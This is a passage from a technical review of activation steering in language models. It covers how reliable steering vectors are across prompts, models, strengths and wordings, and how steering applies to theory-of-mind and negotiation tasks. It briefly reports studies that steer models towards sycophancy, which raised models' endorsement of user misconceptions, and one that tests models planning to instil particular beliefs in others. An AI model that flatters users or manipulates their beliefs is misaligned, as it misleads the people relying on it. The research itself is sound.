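
If only 10 replies in 100 need correcting, a perfect detector would keep g close to zero for the other 90, while a fixed vector would disturb all 90.

The results then depend on the detector. Target steering is also conditional, and its honesty threshold caused harm by classifying neutral text as dishonest. For social reasoning, a modest first step would be to detect whether a question is about someone's belief. This could keep a belief vector from affecting ordinary questions about the present, but it wouldn't prevent the loss of true-belief accuracy, because true-belief questions are about beliefs too.

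### What the social-reasoning studies checked

Most of the social-reasoning studies included only narrow checks for side effects:

| Experiment | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: belief directions in Mistral | Exam questions and three short language tests | Changes of about one point or less |
| Bortoletto and colleagues: contrastive belief vectors | Stories in which the event is irrelevant | Published scores identical to the true-belief scores, so uninformative |
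| Sahin and colleagues: false-belief vector | 225 plain questions about locations | Probability of the correct word fell from 0.90 to 0.63 |
| CoSToM | No general benchmark | – |
| STAR: emotional support | Perplexity | About three times the unsteered level |
| Generosity vector in Llama-3.1-8B | Three reasoning puzzles | Answers barely changed |
| Cooperation direction in Llama-3-8B | Eight tokens of text for each of two prompts | Strong additions produced gibberish; clamping stayed more fluent |

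Zhu and colleagues' result is the most reassuring, but the SPARE results show that exam scores can hold steady while longer reasoning gets worse. In Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, MMLU was more sensitive to steering than two benchmarks of written replies, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

A negotiator also has to remember earlier offers, add up quantities and avoid repeating itself. None of the checks in the table measures these abilities over a whole conversation. Researchers could test them at the steering strength that produces the social gain, and compare the results with those from a prompt that tells the model to consider what the other person wants.

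## Where steering fails to carry over to new inputs, tasks and models

Steering studies usually report an average over many prompts, which can hide the prompts where steering had the opposite effect. Suppose a vector raises a behaviour score by 2 on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other three. The mean change is (7 × 2 − 3 × 1) / 10 = +1.1, so steering seems to work even though it lowered the score on 30% of the prompts.

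A steering vector that works reliably on one set of prompts may fail when the wording, the task, the conversation partner or the model changes. Each kind of change needs its own test, because a vector that works after one may fail after another.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed contrastive vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's opinions and personality. One set tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They computed each vector from 40% of the questions in its set and tested it on a separate 50%, in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

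For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a line to these measurements and called its slope the steerability. A slope of 0.8 means each extra unit of strength raises the logit difference by 0.8. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on that question.

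Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A question can have a negative slope without the model's answer changing. For example, if the logit difference falls from 3 to 2, the model still picks the same answer.

Some of the variation came from the format of the answers. In one set, the vector worked better when the target answer was "B", and in another when it was "A", even though Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter showed the behaviour, which should have prevented this. Vectors also tended to work better when the target was "Yes" than when it was "No". Correcting for a model's usual preference for one letter wouldn't solve this, because the bias is in how much steering changes the answer. The same problem may explain why nearly all of DeepSeek's changed answers on the barista stories went from b to a.

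In some sets, these two biases explained a large part of the variation between questions. In others, most of it remained unexplained.

### Forecasting failure from the examples

Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the activations used to build a vector for signs that the vector would be unreliable. Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these question sets, with 250 pairs of examples for each vector and 500 test questions. Steering shifted the model's responses in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

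Two properties of the examples predicted which sets would be unreliable. The first is directional agreement, the same average cosine that LayerNavigator calls consistency. Two invented behaviours with two pairs each show what it measures:

| | First pair's difference | Second pair's difference | Steering vector | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs agree | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
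| Pairs disagree | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

All four differences have the same length, about 3.2, but in the second row they mostly cancel when averaged. Braun found the same pattern in Llama. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be the reciprocal of this ratio, roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. Even the vectors for the most steerable behaviours therefore matched their own examples only moderately well.

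A short vector also has less effect at a fixed strength, which could explain some of the small average effects. It doesn't explain well why some questions moved the wrong way, since making a vector longer doesn't change its direction.

The second warning sign is overlap between examples and counterexamples of a behaviour along the steering direction. The two groups overlapped for behaviours that steered badly but formed separate clusters for those that steered well. Linear classifiers found other directions that separated the groups even for the difficult behaviours. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the classifiers may have overfitted, as CoSToM's linear probes may have.

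*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tested similar predictors on six newer models and 38 question sets. The best one was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the steering vector)² / (variance within the examples + variance within the counterexamples)

The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. The overall correlation means that the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling separately for differences between question sets and between layers. Directional agreement predicted steerability almost as well. Researchers can calculate both measures before steering anything, so they are an easy way to screen out vectors that probably won't work. But they don't identify the prompts on which steering will shift responses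 the wrong way.

These findings are hard to reconcile with TopoSteer's good results in layers where the pairs differ most. The studies used different measures of success, a slope in logits and the probability of the target answer, which may explain part of the conflict.

### When one direction isn't enough

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to describe how the model represents a behaviour. Suppose that, in the ten prompts from the start of this section, the behaviour raises one number in the activation by 2 in seven prompts and lowers it by 1 in the other three. The contrastive vector is the average, +1.1, so it pushes the model away from the behaviour in those three prompts. A larger dataset would give the same vector, because the average is already correct.

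Rewriting the prompts used to build the vectors didn't make steering much more reliable. Braun built vectors from seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but with every format, steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, although all the tests used one model and one answer format.

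The 36 behaviours did not include false-belief reasoning or negotiation. Researchers could easily check a belief vector's directional agreement, and might find that different kinds of story need different vectors.

### New models and usable strengths

A steering vector normally can't be copied from one model to another, because the same position in the vector means something different in each model. Researchers instead compute a new vector for each model and hope that the same method works.

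Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too. The rank correlation of steerability between the two models was 0.77, and 0.59 when the prompts included new instructions. But the same method can work in one model and fail in another, as Zhu and colleagues' joint belief direction did in Mistral and DeepSeek.

The usable strength also has to be found again for each model. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, steered four models towards or away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They scaled each model's vector to length 1, added it in three layers around layer 20, and tried ten strengths from −6 to 30. They treated a setting as unusable if more than 20% of the answers were garbled or otherwise broken:

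| Model | Strengths that stayed usable | Outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | Collapsed at −6, and at 6 and above |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | 18–26% of answers broken at 6 and 25–57% at −6; collapsed at 20 and above |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | Not tested |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 | Not tested |

The tested strengths were far apart, so Mistral's upper limit could be anywhere between 2.5 and 6. Phi's range is also less impressive than it looks, because most of its answers at high strengths hit the length limit. Still, a strength of 20 was usable in Qwen but destroyed Llama's output. Models with larger activation norms can probably tolerate stronger steering, so reporting strength as a fraction of the typical norm would make studies easier to compare.

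A usable steering strength may still be ineffective. Sharma and colleagues tested the models on questions that came with stored notes about the user's beliefs, some of them mistaken. According to all three AI judges, steering toward sycophancy made Mistral (at 2.5) and Phi (at 28) endorse significantly more misconceptions. Two of the three found the same for Qwen at 28, and none did for Llama at 6. Steering away from sycophancy worked even less well. None of the 600 comparisons with the unsteered models showed a significant reduction after correction for multiple testing.

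The limits also depend on the layer. In a follow-up test at the highest strengths used for the main comparison, positive steering at layer 16 or earlier broke every answer in all four models. A strength copied from a study that steered a later layer could therefore ruin a model's output.

### New wording

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. They computed each vector with a neutral prompt, then added an instruction for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but on average they had less effect, especially in Qwen.

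Steering tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do. Switching to another language changes the wording more drastically, and in the SteerScope tests it usually made steered replies less relevant.

A small change to a false-belief story can reverse the right answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example from Ullman (2023), who took the story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent, so that the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones.

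Such alterations would be a good test of a belief vector. A vector that only pushes a model towards the label, or towards whatever was true earlier, would improve answers about the opaque bag and worsen answers about the transparent one. BigToM's true-belief stories, on which steering made Mistral less accurate, are a mild version of this test. Zhu and colleagues, Bortoletto and colleagues, and Chulo and Joshi all steered models on false-belief questions, but none reports results on stories altered in Ullman's way. Zhu and colleagues' test on ToMi used new wording but standard stories.

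The closest experiment is in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), which tested 17 open-weight models on 12 stories, each in 16 versions. The versions varied whether the character saw an object being moved, the order in which the text mentioned the two locations, and whether the final sentence was "X thinks the book is in the..." or "X goes to get the book from the...".

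The word "thinks" made models more accurate when the belief was false and less accurate when it was true. Larger models were also better at false beliefs but worse at true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learned this pattern from ordinary language, where people often say "Alex thinks" when Alex is wrong. They then steered with a "think" vector and concluded that the vector causes this pattern of answers. Their aim was to explain the models' errors, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can make a model more robust.

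A vector built from questions about what Noor "believes" could partly capture the effect of the word itself. Varying the final sentence, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did, would show whether the vector still works when the question doesn't mention thinking or believing.

### Reasoning as an alternative

Frontier models now do much better on theory-of-mind tests than the small models in most steering studies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, reports that frontier models match people on many of these tests, but that simple changes to the format can still make them fail. They also don't always act on their correct predictions about others.

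Results on tests of action vary a lot between models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to give others particular beliefs. On the false-belief tasks, the published statistics imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One reason for the improvement may be reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Each of the 14 questions was worth one point, with half a point for a partly correct answer or one that the model corrected when asked to explain it:

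| Model | Score out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 |
| Claude, thinking off | 7 |

The two Claude rows are the most useful comparison, because only the thinking setting changed. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and corrected itself only when asked why. de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. This is plausible, but turning thinking off doesn't undo the training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of writing out the reasoning.

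Every model struggled when stories were altered to use transparent containers or to say "on" instead of "in". In one "on" story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu will look on the chest and called the story "a classic false belief task". The intended answer is the suitcase, because Adu would see the flower there after returning to the room. GPT-5 got half a point on each of the two transparent-container questions, and no other model scored on either kind of alteration.

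De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require picturing the scene. Claude may instead have recognised a familiar type of story and missed the detail that mattered. Adding a sentence such as "Adu can see the whole room from the door" would help distinguish these explanations. The study gives no human scores for the new stories, and some people might also answer "the chest". The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

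Reasoning can also produce the same trade-off as a badly chosen steering vector. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from another team for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable effort, on a reworded version of ToMi. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
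| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

More reasoning made o3-mini almost perfect on false beliefs without improving its average. But in the larger o1, more reasoning raised true-belief accuracy from 37% to 49%, while false-belief accuracy stayed above 95%.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning training made the effect of the word "thinks" stronger, which seems to contradict de Haan and colleagues. But the Kouwenhoven study compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word, so the models had no chance to reason first. Reasoning training may help only when a model can write out its reasoning.

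Unlike steering, written reasoning can adapt to each story and needs no access to activations, but it takes much more computation for each answer. The fairest comparison would test one open-weight reasoning model on the same altered stories, with and without steering and with and without written reasoning.

### New tasks and conversation partners

The evidence on new tasks is mixed. Belief directions built on one kind of BigToM question helped models predict actions but did much less to help them infer beliefs from actions, while a generosity vector from the Dictator Game also changed investments in the Trust Game. In both cases, the new task was closely related to the old one. Moving from belief questions to negotiation would be a much bigger step, which neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues tested.

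There is even less evidence about new conversation partners. Mistral-7B played every partner in the STAR experiments, and nobody replied to the lines CoSToM generated. Sun and Zhang described a partner's past behaviour in the prompt, which is a start, but there was no partner to respond to an offer. In a real conversation, each reply changes what the steered model reads next, so a small difference between partners can grow over several turns.

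An average over bargaining partners could hide opposite effects, just as an average over prompts could. A buyer steered to be polite might save $5 with a seller who rewards courtesy but pay $5 more to one who takes it as weakness. Researchers could check for this by having the same steered buyer bargain with several models and with people, and reporting the price for each.
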